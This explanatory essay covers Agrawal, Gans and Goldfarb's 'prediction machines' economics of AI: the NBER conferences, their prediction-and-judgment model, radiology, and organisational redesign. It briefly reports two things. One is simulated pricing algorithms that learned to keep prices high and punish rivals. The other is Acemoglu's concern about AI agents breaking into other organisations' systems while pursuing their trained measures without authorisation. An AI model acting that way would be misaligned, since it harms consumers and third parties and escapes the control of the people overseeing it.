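# The Prediction Machines Framework of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb and the NBER Conferences on the Economics of AI

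## The claim that AI makes prediction cheap, and how it framed the NBER conferences

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Since 2016 they have argued that, for an economist, recent artificial intelligence amounts to a single change: prediction has become cheap. Their two books for business readers, *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), set out the idea. In 2017 they also started an annual conference on the economics of AI at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit American organisation whose affiliates include many of the country's best-known academic economists.

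Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto programme that advises young science and technology companies. Gans has been its chief economist and Goldfarb its chief data scientist. All three disclose their roles in the author notes to *Prediction Machines*. The lab works with AI start-ups and helped to pay for the early conferences. The three economists therefore have a commercial interest in the idea as well as a scholarly one, through the lab and their books.

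### The argument

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), a short article by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb for the *Harvard Business Review* website, already contains most of the theory. It begins with the internet boom. In 1995 enthusiasts were announcing a "New Economy", but most economists did not believe them. The economists saw a fall in the cost of search and communication, and expected people to do more of both and more of whatever they do alongside them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb think this was about right, and they propose to treat machine intelligence the same way, by identifying what has become cheap and working out what people will do with more of it.

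Their example is arithmetic. Semiconductors made calculation very cheap, which lowered the cost of work that already consisted of calculation, such as accounting. People also began to use arithmetic on problems they had not thought of as arithmetic before. Photography, for example, relied on film and chemicals until engineers turned it into a computing problem. This raised demand for the hardware and software inside digital cameras, which are complements to arithmetic (people use them together with it), and lowered demand for film chemicals, which are a substitute (people use them in its place).

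Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, as computers lowered the cost of arithmetic. Managing inventory and forecasting demand were always prediction problems, and machine learning makes them cheaper to solve. The more interesting cases are problems that people have recast as prediction, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's main example is driving. Self-driving vehicles used to work only in places like warehouses, where programmers could list the situations a vehicle might meet and write a rule for each, such as slowing down if an object approaches. City streets present too many situations to list, so engineers stopped writing rules and had the machine predict what a human driver would do. They fitted cars with cameras, radar and laser sensors, had people drive them for millions of miles, and matched the sensor data to how the driver steered, braked and accelerated. The system learned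 from those pairs to predict the driver's response to each new second of data.

The last step of the argument concerns who gains and who loses. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb break any human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. When a patient comes in with a pain, the x-rays and blood tests are data, and the diagnosis, along with the probable effect of each treatment, is prediction. Deciding which treatment suits the patient, given their age, family and feelings about the side effects, is judgment, which in their sense means working out how much each possible result is worth. Giving the treatment is the action. A machine that predicts well is a substitute for human skill at prediction, so that skill loses value. The other inputs are complements. Cheaper diagnosis leads to more diagnoses and so to more decisions about treatment, which raises demand for people who can make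 them.

Readers objected to this almost at once. When Gans reposted the article on his blog, one asked why judgment should be a complement to prediction, since a machine that can predict what people would agree on in an ethical dilemma can simply adopt their answer. Another argued that predicting the state of the world is a complement to judgment, but predicting what a person would do is a substitute for it, and the driving example is of the second kind. This seems right, because a system that has learned when drivers brake has learned their trade-off between speed and safety as well as how they read the road. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already partly conceded the point in the article, where they wrote that the distinction between prediction and judgment is not clear cut and that some judgment tasks will become prediction tasks. They still held that judgment would become more valuable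 overall, but they supported this only with the medical illustration and gave no data.

A third reader accepted that jobs requiring empathy would outlast the others, but concluded that displaced programmers and bankers would crowd into them and push the pay down. The theory of complements explains demand, but wages also depend on supply. Cheap prediction could therefore make judgment more useful to everyone while the people who exercise it earn less.

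### What counts as prediction

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "prediction" in the statistical sense, which is broader than forecasting the future. Their *Introduction* to the book from the first conference describes machine learning as a tool that uses available information to fill in missing information. The missing information may be about the future, such as next month's sales, but it can also be the name of an animal in a photograph or the English translation of a French sentence. Their claim about prediction therefore also covers search engines, image recognition and translation.

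Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb exclude systems that run on hand-written rules from their definition of AI because they want to explain a recent change. People called such systems artificial intelligence for decades, but the current excitement comes from machine learning, whose uses have grown quickly since 2012, and above all from deep learning. Defining AI as prediction also has a practical advantage. Dictionaries define AI as whatever normally takes human intelligence, and what qualifies changes over time. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, for example, people classified chess as computer science. The meaning of "prediction" is stable, and one can at least imagine prediction having a price.

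In the same introduction, however, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb admit that economists have no good measure of how much AI improves, comparable to processor speed for chips or horsepower for engines, and so cannot compute a quality-adjusted price. In 2019, therefore, there was no price series to support the theory that the price of prediction was falling. The fall was clear enough from the new things machines could do, but nobody could say how large it was or compare it with the fall in the cost of arithmetic.

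Not everyone at the first conference accepted the definition. The editors distinguish three things called AI: machine learning, general intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence, and automation. They say most chapters concern the first. In his chapter on the technology, Matt Taddy treats prediction by machine learning as one component of a true artificial intelligence, a narrower role than the editors give it.

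### The conferences since 2017

The first meeting took place in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017, with funding from the NBER's digitisation initiative, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Creative Destruction Lab. In the invitation, the organisers again used the 1995 comparison. They imagined leading economists meeting that year to plan research on the internet, and wanted 30 economists to do the same for AI, looking 20 years ahead. Speakers sketched the open questions on a topic close to their own expertise, without having to bring a finished paper, and a discussant replied to each. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has fourteen papers, on subjects including privacy, trade and economic growth. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov sat on a panel at dinner.

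Catherine Tucker of MIT joined as a fourth organiser in 2018, and the meeting moved towards ordinary research. The abstracts in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cover a range of topics. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put pairs of simple learning algorithms into a simulated market and found that the algorithms, with no prior knowledge of the market, learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. Bo Cowgill studied judges in Broward County, Florida, who see a defendant's computed risk of reoffending only as low, medium or high. He found that defendants whose underlying scores were just above a cut-off spent an average of ten more days in jail before trial than those just below it.

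By the third conference, the usual format was 20 minutes for the presenter, 10 for the discussant and 15 for questions, with shorter slots for some papers (NBER, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The 2020 meeting moved to Zoom (NBER, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence, Fall 2020*). In 2022 the organisers gave the second day to health care. The 2023 conference lasted one day, and its funders included Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as well as the Sloan Foundation (NBER, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2023). The programme included a paper by researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere on which jobs language models might affect, and one by Charles Jones of Stanford on how much risk to human existence would be worth accepting for faster growth. Much of the 2024 conference was about politics and regulation, including a paper on AI and nation building (NBER, *Economics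 of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The call for papers for the tenth and latest conference, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Economic Perspectives on AI in China*, lists the dates as 23 and 24 September 2026 in Toronto, with Sloan funding and the same four organisers as before. Agrawal has also helped run a separate workshop at Stanford (NBER 2025) on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and helped edit *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026).

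### How much of the agenda came from the framework

The contents of the book from the first conference, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019), suggest that the prediction framework had only a modest influence on the agenda, even though Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb sent the invitations and edited the book. The framework supplied their definition of AI, much of the language in their introduction, and one of the 24 chapters. Most of the other contributors used their own analytical tools.

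The editors group the chapters under four themes. The first is AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The concept comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use it to explain why productivity growth was so low while AI was advancing so fast. They weigh four explanations (false hopes, mismeasurement, gains that merely move from one group to another, and delay) and settle on delay, because firms had yet to build the new skills, processes and business models that the technology needs. They note that in the last wave of computerisation, these intangible assets were worth about ten times the direct investment in hardware. Complements are central to their argument, as they are to the Toronto authors',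 but it does not depend on AI being a form of prediction.

Growth, jobs and inequality make up the second theme, which has the most chapters. Two of these chapters make arguments that do not need a theory of prediction. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a collection of tasks. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which lowers labour's share of income, and the creation of new tasks restores some of it. Their evidence comes from factory robots, which the editors class as automation rather than AI as such. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones build on the task approach and add William Baumol's 1967 idea that when some sectors improve quickly, the slow but indispensable ones come to dominate spending and hold back overall growth.

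Prediction matters more in the chapters on regulation, the third theme, but as a fact about statistics. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, observes that accuracy rises only with the square root of the amount of data, so a firm needs four times the data to become twice as accurate. He then applies the standard economics of competition to firms that hold a lot of data. The last theme is the effect of AI on economic research. Susan Athey separates problems of prediction, at which machine learning excels, from questions of cause and effect, where it needs help. She builds on "Prediction Policy Problems", a paper that Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues published in 2015. Economists were thus already treating machine learning as a prediction tool that feeds into decisions a year before the *Harvard Business Review* article, so a later paper that does the same may not have been influenced by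 the Toronto group.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's own chapter, a formal treatment of prediction and judgment, clearly came out of the framework, as did the reply by Andrea Prat of Columbia. Economists usually assume that a decision-maker knows what each outcome is worth. Prat agrees that they would learn something by dropping this assumption, and uses university admissions as an example. An algorithm can learn from past students which applicants will get high grades, but no one at the university knows how admitting people with high grades affects its long-term goals. Patrick Francois reaches a similar conclusion in his comment on the growth chapter. He starts from Baumol's point about sectors with slow productivity growth and asks which tasks will be left for people. If machines come to do every task better, he argues, people will still have to tell them what to aim for, which is a political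 problem. He links the problem of agreeing on values to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the difficulty of combining many people's preferences. The editors do not connect his argument to their own chapter.

The editors' summary of the volume fits this reading. Agrawal and colleagues write that, to the extent that the contributors agreed on the important questions, they agreed about AI as a general purpose technology and its consequences for growth and inequality. The editors do not list cheap prediction among the points of consensus.

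Two people who attended the 2019 conference left accounts of it. Goldfarb had an interest in reporting support for his own framework, but he wrote on the blog Digitopoly that Francois had called the task-based model the canonical way to understand the effects of AI. Bresnahan then attacked that model and debated it on a panel with David Autor and Restrepo. In Goldfarb's summary, the model is useful for studying the demand for labour but of little use for studying competition between whole systems of production. He also reported a remark by Mara Lederman, a Toronto colleague, that was much closer to the prediction view. She said economists should leave contests between prediction methods to others and study how better prediction changes decisions and, through them, markets.

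The other account is by Juan Mateos-Garcia of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, who had a paper on the programme. He describes "prediction machines" in a prelude, then names the task-based model as the dominant framework for AI and labour. He complained that most papers equated AI with deep learning and treated its arrival as a shock from outside the economy, leaving the economics of AI research unexamined. The Toronto framework makes both simplifications. It takes the fall in the cost of prediction as given and deals with the consequences. But economists have often treated new technologies this way, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone was following the organisers' lead.

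The organisers taught the framework directly at a workshop they held for young scholars the day before the 2018 conference. The timetable in NBER (2018) lists a session by Gans on prediction and judgment, alongside one by Benjamin Jones on growth and another by Brynjolfsson on work, so even there the framework was one approach among several. NBER's 2018 programme for the main conference lists no paper by any of the four organisers.

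The influence of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's ideas is clearest in health care. For the 2022 meeting they asked economists how AI might allow a "reimagining of the healthcare system", wording close to the argument of *Power and Prediction*, published that year, that large gains require people to redesign whole systems. In the introduction to *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges*, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024) report that the four invited papers attributed the slow adoption of AI to doctors' incentives, management, access to data and uncertain regulation. Much of this was already familiar to health economists. One comment, by Kate Bundorf and Maria Polyakova, does divide the work as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would. In their account, the machine predicts, the patient has preferences that may be only half formed, and the clinicians who gain are those good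 at helping patients turn a prediction into a decision. The editors describe the comment's framework as decision-making under uncertainty, which economists have known for decades, and do not claim it as their own.

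## Prediction and judgment

The claim that cheap prediction makes human judgment more valuable depends on where prediction stops and judgment starts. In 2016 the three economists illustrated that boundary only with a medical example. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019), their chapter in the first conference book, gives an exact definition and a small mathematical model.

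### What judgment means

In standard decision theory, a person picks an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. The action and the state together determine the payoff, u(x, θ). The person has probabilities for the possible states and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A prediction improves those probabilities. The theory assumes that the person already knows the function u, that is, what every action would be worth in every state.

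Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that payoffs are already known. In their model, someone has to discover the payoffs in each state, which takes time and effort. They call this process judgment. In everyday use, the word also covers judging whether a witness is lying or whether it will rain, but in the model these count as prediction because they are questions about the state of the world.

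Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the example of credit card fraud. A bank has to approve or refuse each transaction. If it knew for certain which transactions were fraudulent, it would refuse those and approve the rest. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that paying out on a fraud costs nine times as much as turning away an honest customer. The bank should then refuse any transaction with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. A better fraud detector improves the estimate of the probability but does not determine the threshold.

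Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, finds this example convincing and adds that fraudsters will change their behaviour once the bank installs a detector, as university applicants do when admissions offices change their criteria. The bank therefore has to work out, without data, how people will respond to a system it has not yet switched on.

### The model with two states

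The person in the model chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, which pays either a high amount R or a low amount r. There are two possible states of the world, and before judging, the person knows only that the risky action has probability v of paying R in each state. The person can think about one state at a time, and each period of thinking has probability λ of revealing the payoff in that state. If it doesn't, the person has to wait another period, which multiplies the value of later payoffs by a discount factor δ. Together, λ and δ give a single measure of the quality of judgment, λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ). Judging a state multiplies the eventual payoff by λ̂, so a value of 1 means that judgment is instant, and a value of 0.9 means that delay reduces the payoff by a tenth.

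Consider an example in which S = 6, R = 10, r = 0, v = 0.5 and state 1 has a probability of 0.55. With neither prediction nor judgment, the risky action has an expected value of 5, so the person chooses the safe action and gets 6. Perfect prediction alone does not change this choice, because the person knows which state is coming but not whether the risky action pays 10 or 0 in it, and its expected value is still 5.

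Free judgment alone raises the average payoff to 7. One time in four, the person finds that the risky action pays 10 in both states and takes it. Otherwise the person takes the safe action, which pays 6, because a risky action that pays off only in state 1 is worth 5.5 on average. With both prediction and judgment, the person learns the state and what the risky action pays in it, and gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 8.

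When judgment is costly, the value of adding prediction depends on how good the judgment is:

| Quality of judgment (λ̂) | Payoff with judgment alone | Payoff with judgment and prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.97 | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

When λ̂ is 0.75 or less, judgment is so slow that the person does better to take the safe payoff of 6 at once, even with a prediction. Above 0.75, the gain from prediction rises with λ̂, because someone who knows which state is coming can judge that state and ignore the other. The gain peaks when λ̂ is about 0.969. Beyond that, a person without a prediction does better to judge the second state too if the first favours the risky action. Faster judgment can then speed up two judgments for that person but only one for someone with a prediction, so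 the advantage of having the prediction shrinks.

Prediction and judgment are therefore complements over a middle range and substitutes once judgment is very good. Agrawal and colleagues prove the upper limit of this range as a proposition, but in their conclusion they give only the lower one, saying that the two are generally complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". The omission makes little difference to the amounts in this example, since free judgment still adds 2 with a prediction and only 1 without. It matters more for the argument about the future, because prediction reduces the value of further improvements in judgment when judgment is almost free, as it would be if machines learned to do it.

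The result also depends on what judgment reveals. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) describe a person who may notice either a hidden opportunity, which makes the risky action better than it looked, or a hidden cost, which makes it worse. Without a prediction, the person would choose the safe action, so only a hidden opportunity could change the decision. After a prediction that conditions are good, the person would choose the risky action, so only a hidden cost could change it. Better prediction is therefore a substitute for skill at spotting opportunities and a complement to skill at spotting costs. For someone equally good at both, prediction and judgment are complements only if S − r is more than twice R − S. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because S − r is 6 and twice R − S is 8.

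The two papers also differ on which predictions a good judge should want. In the 2019 chapter, better judgment favours accurate predictions over frequent ones. In the 2018 paper, it can favour frequent, less reliable ones, because a person who is good at spotting hidden costs has some protection against a bad recommendation. Prat concludes that AI will increase the demand for judgment, but the two models together don't support so strong a conclusion. In the abstract of a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are more careful, writing that cognitive tools "may or may not be complements to judgment", depending on the type of judgment.

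### Many states

Real decisions involve far more than two states. When the model is extended to many states, a machine can identify some exactly, but for the rest it can predict only that one of them will occur. Agrawal and colleagues speculate about how decisions would then be divided between machines and people. Machines would handle frequent states, because people have met them often enough to know the best action and write it down. In driving, for example, it is fairly easy to specify what a car should do once its surroundings are known. States that no one can predict would get a default action, which a machine can also carry out. People would judge the states in between, which a machine can predict but which are too unusual for anyone to have worked out the best action beforehand.

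With the payoffs from the example and λ̂ at 0.9, an automated state is worth 8, a judged state 7.2 and a default state 6. Better prediction moves states from the default to human judgment, and each move gains 1.2 and creates work for people. But moving a state from a person to a machine gains another 0.8, so an employer has a reason to study what the person does and program it. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility and do not claim that human work must grow. They also question the common view that people will keep the most complex tasks, because if nobody knows how to improve on the default in a complex situation, a machine can apply it as well as anyone.

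### Radiology

The chapter's test case is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that AI would soon end the profession, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton said it was no longer worth training radiologists.

A radiologist who looks at an image and tells another doctor what it probably shows is making a prediction. A machine might estimate that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, someone still has to judge what a biopsy and doing nothing would each be worth in each of the three cases. Agrawal and colleagues expect better prediction to lead to fewer invasive examinations, because a scan is useful mainly when it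 makes doctors confident enough to skip one. They leave open whether radiologists will keep their jobs, since the judgment might fall to radiologists, to a doctor involved later in the patient's care, or to a new specialist who combines radiology with pathology.

Ten years on, radiologists are in demand and well paid. Radiologists surveyed by Medscape, a medical news company, earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, though the sample included only about 177 of them (Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). Doximity, a professional network for doctors, surveyed far more physicians and put the rise at 6.6%, with radiology the seventh most recruited specialty. Radiologists were also among the heaviest users of AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, so hospitals ignoring the technology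 cannot explain the demand.

Hinton was wrong about the first decade, but this only weakly supports the prediction framework. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) explains that demand for scans has outgrown the workforce as the American population ages and cancer rates rise. Radiologists' pay would probably have risen even if they exercised no judgment.

Radiologists also still spend time on prediction. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection software can slow them down because they have to track down every finding and decide which are false (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)). This work involves checking predictions, not weighing payoffs. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that no one can safely delegate a task without understanding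 it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If so, human skill at prediction keeps some value as long as machines make mistakes that people can catch. The economist Luis Garicano gives a different explanation, that legal liability and the variation between real cases keep a person in the job.

### Why people often fail to gain from predictions

In the two-state model, any prediction a person receives is correct, and the person knows it. Real users have to decide how much to trust a prediction, and they often trust it too much or too little. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They attribute this to double counting, in which a doctor reads a test result, then sees an AI estimate that already includes that result, and treats the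 two as separate pieces of evidence.

In their model, the harm this does depends on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has. With little overlap, people gain even from a weak system. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With a large overlap, assistance is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over completely. If AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, automation becomes the best option in all three cases.

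Even people who avoid double counting can have difficulty combining their forecasts with an AI's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a rational person who does not know how good the AI is at the task. If the AI's errors tend to run opposite to the person's, some rule for combining the two forecasts is sure to help. If the two tend to make the same errors, such a rule exists only when the AI is good enough, and the person poor enough, to make up for the shared errors. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model forecasts on real benchmarks and found that the errors did tend to coincide. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it.

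Both papers take the payoffs as known, so the problem they describe arises because people make their own predictions alongside the machine's. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's division of labour would avoid this if people left prediction to the machine and supplied only judgment. But a doctor who did that would have to ignore anything they had noticed at the bedside that was missing from the machine's data.

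### Whether machines can learn to judge

In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can judge. They argued that, outside simple experiments in closed settings, an AI had no way to work out what people value. They also assumed that whatever a person learns by judging is lost once the decision is made, so no stock of past judgments builds up for a machine to learn from. They reported that most of their results still hold when judgment builds up through experience.

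Agrawal and colleagues end the 2018 paper by conjecturing that each human intervention becomes data. If a doctor keeps overruling a machine because of some hidden cost, the machine can learn when that cost arises, and prediction then replaces judgment. They name three limits: workers may sabotage the training of their replacements, rare events provide too few examples, and privacy makes some data unavailable. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepted that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment, and added that people's tastes change. He credited the idea to Prat's comment, but Prat wrote there that judgment "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data".

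Developers of language models now deliberately train models to predict human judgment. Usually, hired raters compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers the raters would prefer, including answers they haven't seen. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts raters will like. Hired raters have less reason for sabotage than employees who are training their own replacements, so the first of the three limits looks weaker than it did in 2018.

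Goldfarb answers that people move up to higher-level judgments. One of the hosts, Seth Benzell, offered him a case in which a machine sees a crowd with umbrellas and infers rain, when the people are protesters. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. If the mistake leaves an automatic sprinkler off and the plants die, judgment for him means deciding whether that loss is bad enough to justify getting a better forecast or running the sprinkler regardless. The other host, Andrey Fradkin, replied that a model may already be able to make that decision. Goldfarb's position is consistent but close to true by definition. The 2018 paper defines judgment as whatever people cannot describe to a machine, which is no guide to how much judgment will be left to people.

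Machines are also taking over some of the work of evaluation. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) asks what happens when evaluation becomes very cheap. Jev, made by the company TypeSafe AI, returns a decision with a probability attached, which other software can act on without a person reading it. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them. Hill separates scoring something against a criterion, which machines can do cheaply, from deciding which considerations matter and from authorising the action. Scoring already covers part of what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call judgment, since ranking two options means saying which is worth more. But more evaluation does not bring a proportionate gain in reliability. Hill cites a test in which nine leading language models, used as judges, shared so many errors that together they provided about as much information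 as two independent votes.

Gans still holds that the judgment is human. In October 2026 Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose task-based model competes with the prediction framework, posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans answered each one. Acemoglu suggested that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and asked whose objectives the systems serve. Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* by repeating a point from *Prediction Machines*, that with machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function". The formula that a system learns to minimise and the system's guardrails both express someone's preferences, and people who rate a model's answers put their own judgment into it. Gans grants that this gives the staff of AI companies influence over everyone else, and that users may not notice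 the staff's biases.

Gans is right about where the values come from, but choosing an objective once is different from judging each case. In the 2019 model, judgment takes effort because someone has to work out the payoffs in each state. A bank manager who tells a system to minimise fraud losses has not considered what it would cost to refuse a regular customer's card while the customer is on holiday. The system will assign that refusal a cost, possibly zero, even if nobody has thought about it. Gans's point also doesn't show that demand for people with good judgment will rise, because a few people's choices can now serve millions of users. Goldfarb said much the same in his interview, observing that AI scales the judgment of a small number of model builders and gives them extraordinary power.

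Acemoglu was worried about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. He suspects that the agents were pursuing the measures they had been trained on, which nobody could specify completely, in ways nobody had authorised. If he is right, people did not control the result even though they chose the objective. Gans accepts that AI can be distorted in this way, but rejects Acemoglu's proposal to confine it to safe domains because that would stop people from experimenting. He would rather deal with failures as they appear. People would then have to examine each failure and decide how bad it was, which is judgment in the sense of the 2019 chapter.

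## Why large gains need redesigned systems

By 2022 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had to explain why cheap prediction had changed so little. Measured productivity growth had halved over the previous decade, according to *Power and Prediction Book Summary*, a reader's notes on their second book. In *Power and Prediction* they call this period the "Between Times", when people have seen what AI can do but have not yet adopted it widely. They argue that most firms have put AI into organisations designed when prediction was poor, where it can't achieve much.

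### Point, application and system solutions

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb sort uses of AI by how much else has to change. A point solution improves an existing decision, as a better fraud detector does for a bank, and the firm can adopt it without changing anything else. An application solution makes a new decision possible, also without changes elsewhere. A system solution is worthwhile only if people also change other decisions connected to it.

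Factories used all three kinds of solution as they adopted electricity. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through a network of shafts and belts, so owners had to put the machines where the shafts ran. Some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and the layout, a point solution that saved fuel. Fitting a motor to a single machine was an application solution, because workers could then run that machine without running the others. The largest gains came from a system solution, when owners realised that machines no longer had to stand near a shaft and rearranged whole factories to follow the order of the work.

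This took decades. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and electric motors provided about 78% of capacity in 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory. These figures measure the use of motors rather than the redesign of factories, so they establish the delay but not its cause.

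AI may well spread faster. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), many of the complements businesses need, such as data, computing power and cloud services, are already in place, and many users get generative AI as a new feature in an app they already have. But these complements are technical, and a hospital can have excellent cloud services and still divide work between doctors and nurses as it did before.

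### Rules in place of decisions

Much of what firms would have to redesign consists of rules. People who can't predict what situation they will face often stop deciding case by case and do the same thing every time. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, a 2022 working paper by the three economists, uses "rule" in this sense and "decision" for choosing an action based on the predicted situation. Because a rule is sometimes wrong, organisations add procedures to limit the damage, and these procedures can hinder the adoption of AI.

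American network television, for example, gave eight minutes of every half hour to advertising, so writers made every episode 22 minutes long, with pauses for the advertisements. *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, an extract from the book by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans, compares this with YouTube, where videos can be any length and AI predicts which video and which advertisement will appeal to each viewer. The same AI would be worth much less to a network. Everyone watching a channel sees the same thing, so the network could only pick the advertisement that appealed to the most people.

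Schools similarly have a rule that children of the same age study the same curriculum. An AI that predicted the best next lesson for each child would help only a little, because a pupil who finished the year's mathematics early would still have a teacher trained for that year's mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues describe a hypothetical school that keeps classes together by age for social reasons but assigns tutors by subject and ability. The same AI would help more there.

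In 2020 a single case of Covid at a workplace could send hundreds of uninfected people home, because nobody knew who had caught it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb helped to develop a rapid testing programme, which turned this into a prediction problem. Katsomitros writes in *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI* that rigid rules on privacy, data security and waste disposal hindered the programme.

### Who gets to decide

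Redesign also changes who has power. A person who both predicts and judges normally makes the decision, but once a machine supplies the prediction, someone else can supply the judgment. Decision rights then "flow to where judgment is still needed", as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) write in *From prediction to transformation*, an article published alongside the book.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use taxis as an example. London cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets so that they can predict the fastest route. Navigation software makes the same prediction for anyone who can drive. For an experienced cab driver it is a modest point solution, but ride-hailing companies built a new system around it, using drivers who had never done the training. Their software also matches drivers to passengers and sets the fare. Better prediction helped make this system possible, but the companies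 also needed smartphones and online payment, and much of their power comes from owning the app through which drivers and passengers find each other.

Insurance shows why people inside a firm might resist redesign. Underwriters, who assess risks and price them, have traditionally been the most powerful people in the business. In an interview for UX Magazine's *Cheap Prediction, Expensive Change*, Goldfarb pointed out that better prediction could also help insurers prevent losses, for instance with sensors and faster repairs. An insurer that did this would depend more on marketing and service design, and its underwriters would matter less even if the firm gained overall.

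Power can also move for reasons unrelated to judgment. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a paper for the NBER's book on transformative AI, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. A manager who knows which customers pay late has some bargaining power as long as nobody else knows. If a system records that knowledge, the owner can give the manager's decisions to someone else, however good the manager's judgment is.

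### A model of two connected decisions

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models part of this argument. It responds to Timothy Bresnahan, who had argued that AI would spread first in modular organisations, where people can change one part without disturbing the rest. Amazon, for example, can change its recommendation engine without reorganising its warehouses, and a customer may buy an imperfect recommendation because it is in stock and convenient. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and posts them to customers, is less modular because stocking and shipping the clothes is worth nothing if the customer sends them back.

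In the model, one manager makes a main decision, such as what to recommend, and another makes a supporting decision, such as what to stock. Getting the main decision right is worth α, and matching the supporting decision to it is worth γ. Doing both can earn a joint payoff β, which is larger than α + γ. The firm's degree of modularity, m, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much it earns from the separate payoffs and how much from the joint one:

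R = m(α × main decision right + γ × decisions match) + (1 − m)(β × both)

Each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Without AI, the first manager always takes the action most likely to be right, which succeeds with probability ρ. The second manager knows which action that will be and always matches it. With AI, the first manager always knows the right action, so the action varies. The second manager can't see the choice and does best to keep preparing for the usual action, so the two decisions match only with probability ρ.

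Suppose that α = 4, γ = 3, β = 10 and ρ = 0.4. Suppose also that the first manager can warn the second, at a cost of 1, whenever the AI recommends something unusual, which happens 60% of the time. The average payoffs are then:

| | Fully modular firm (m = 1) | Tightly connected firm (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI without communication | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| AI with communication | 6.4 | 9.4 |

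With AI alone, the modular firm gains 2.4 from better recommendations and loses 1.8 from worse stocking. If γ were larger than α, the loss would exceed the gain and the firm would do better without AI. In the tightly connected firm, AI alone adds nothing, because the firm still earns β only when the usual action is right. Adding communication more than doubles that firm's payoff, because it can then make the right recommendation and have the stock to match.

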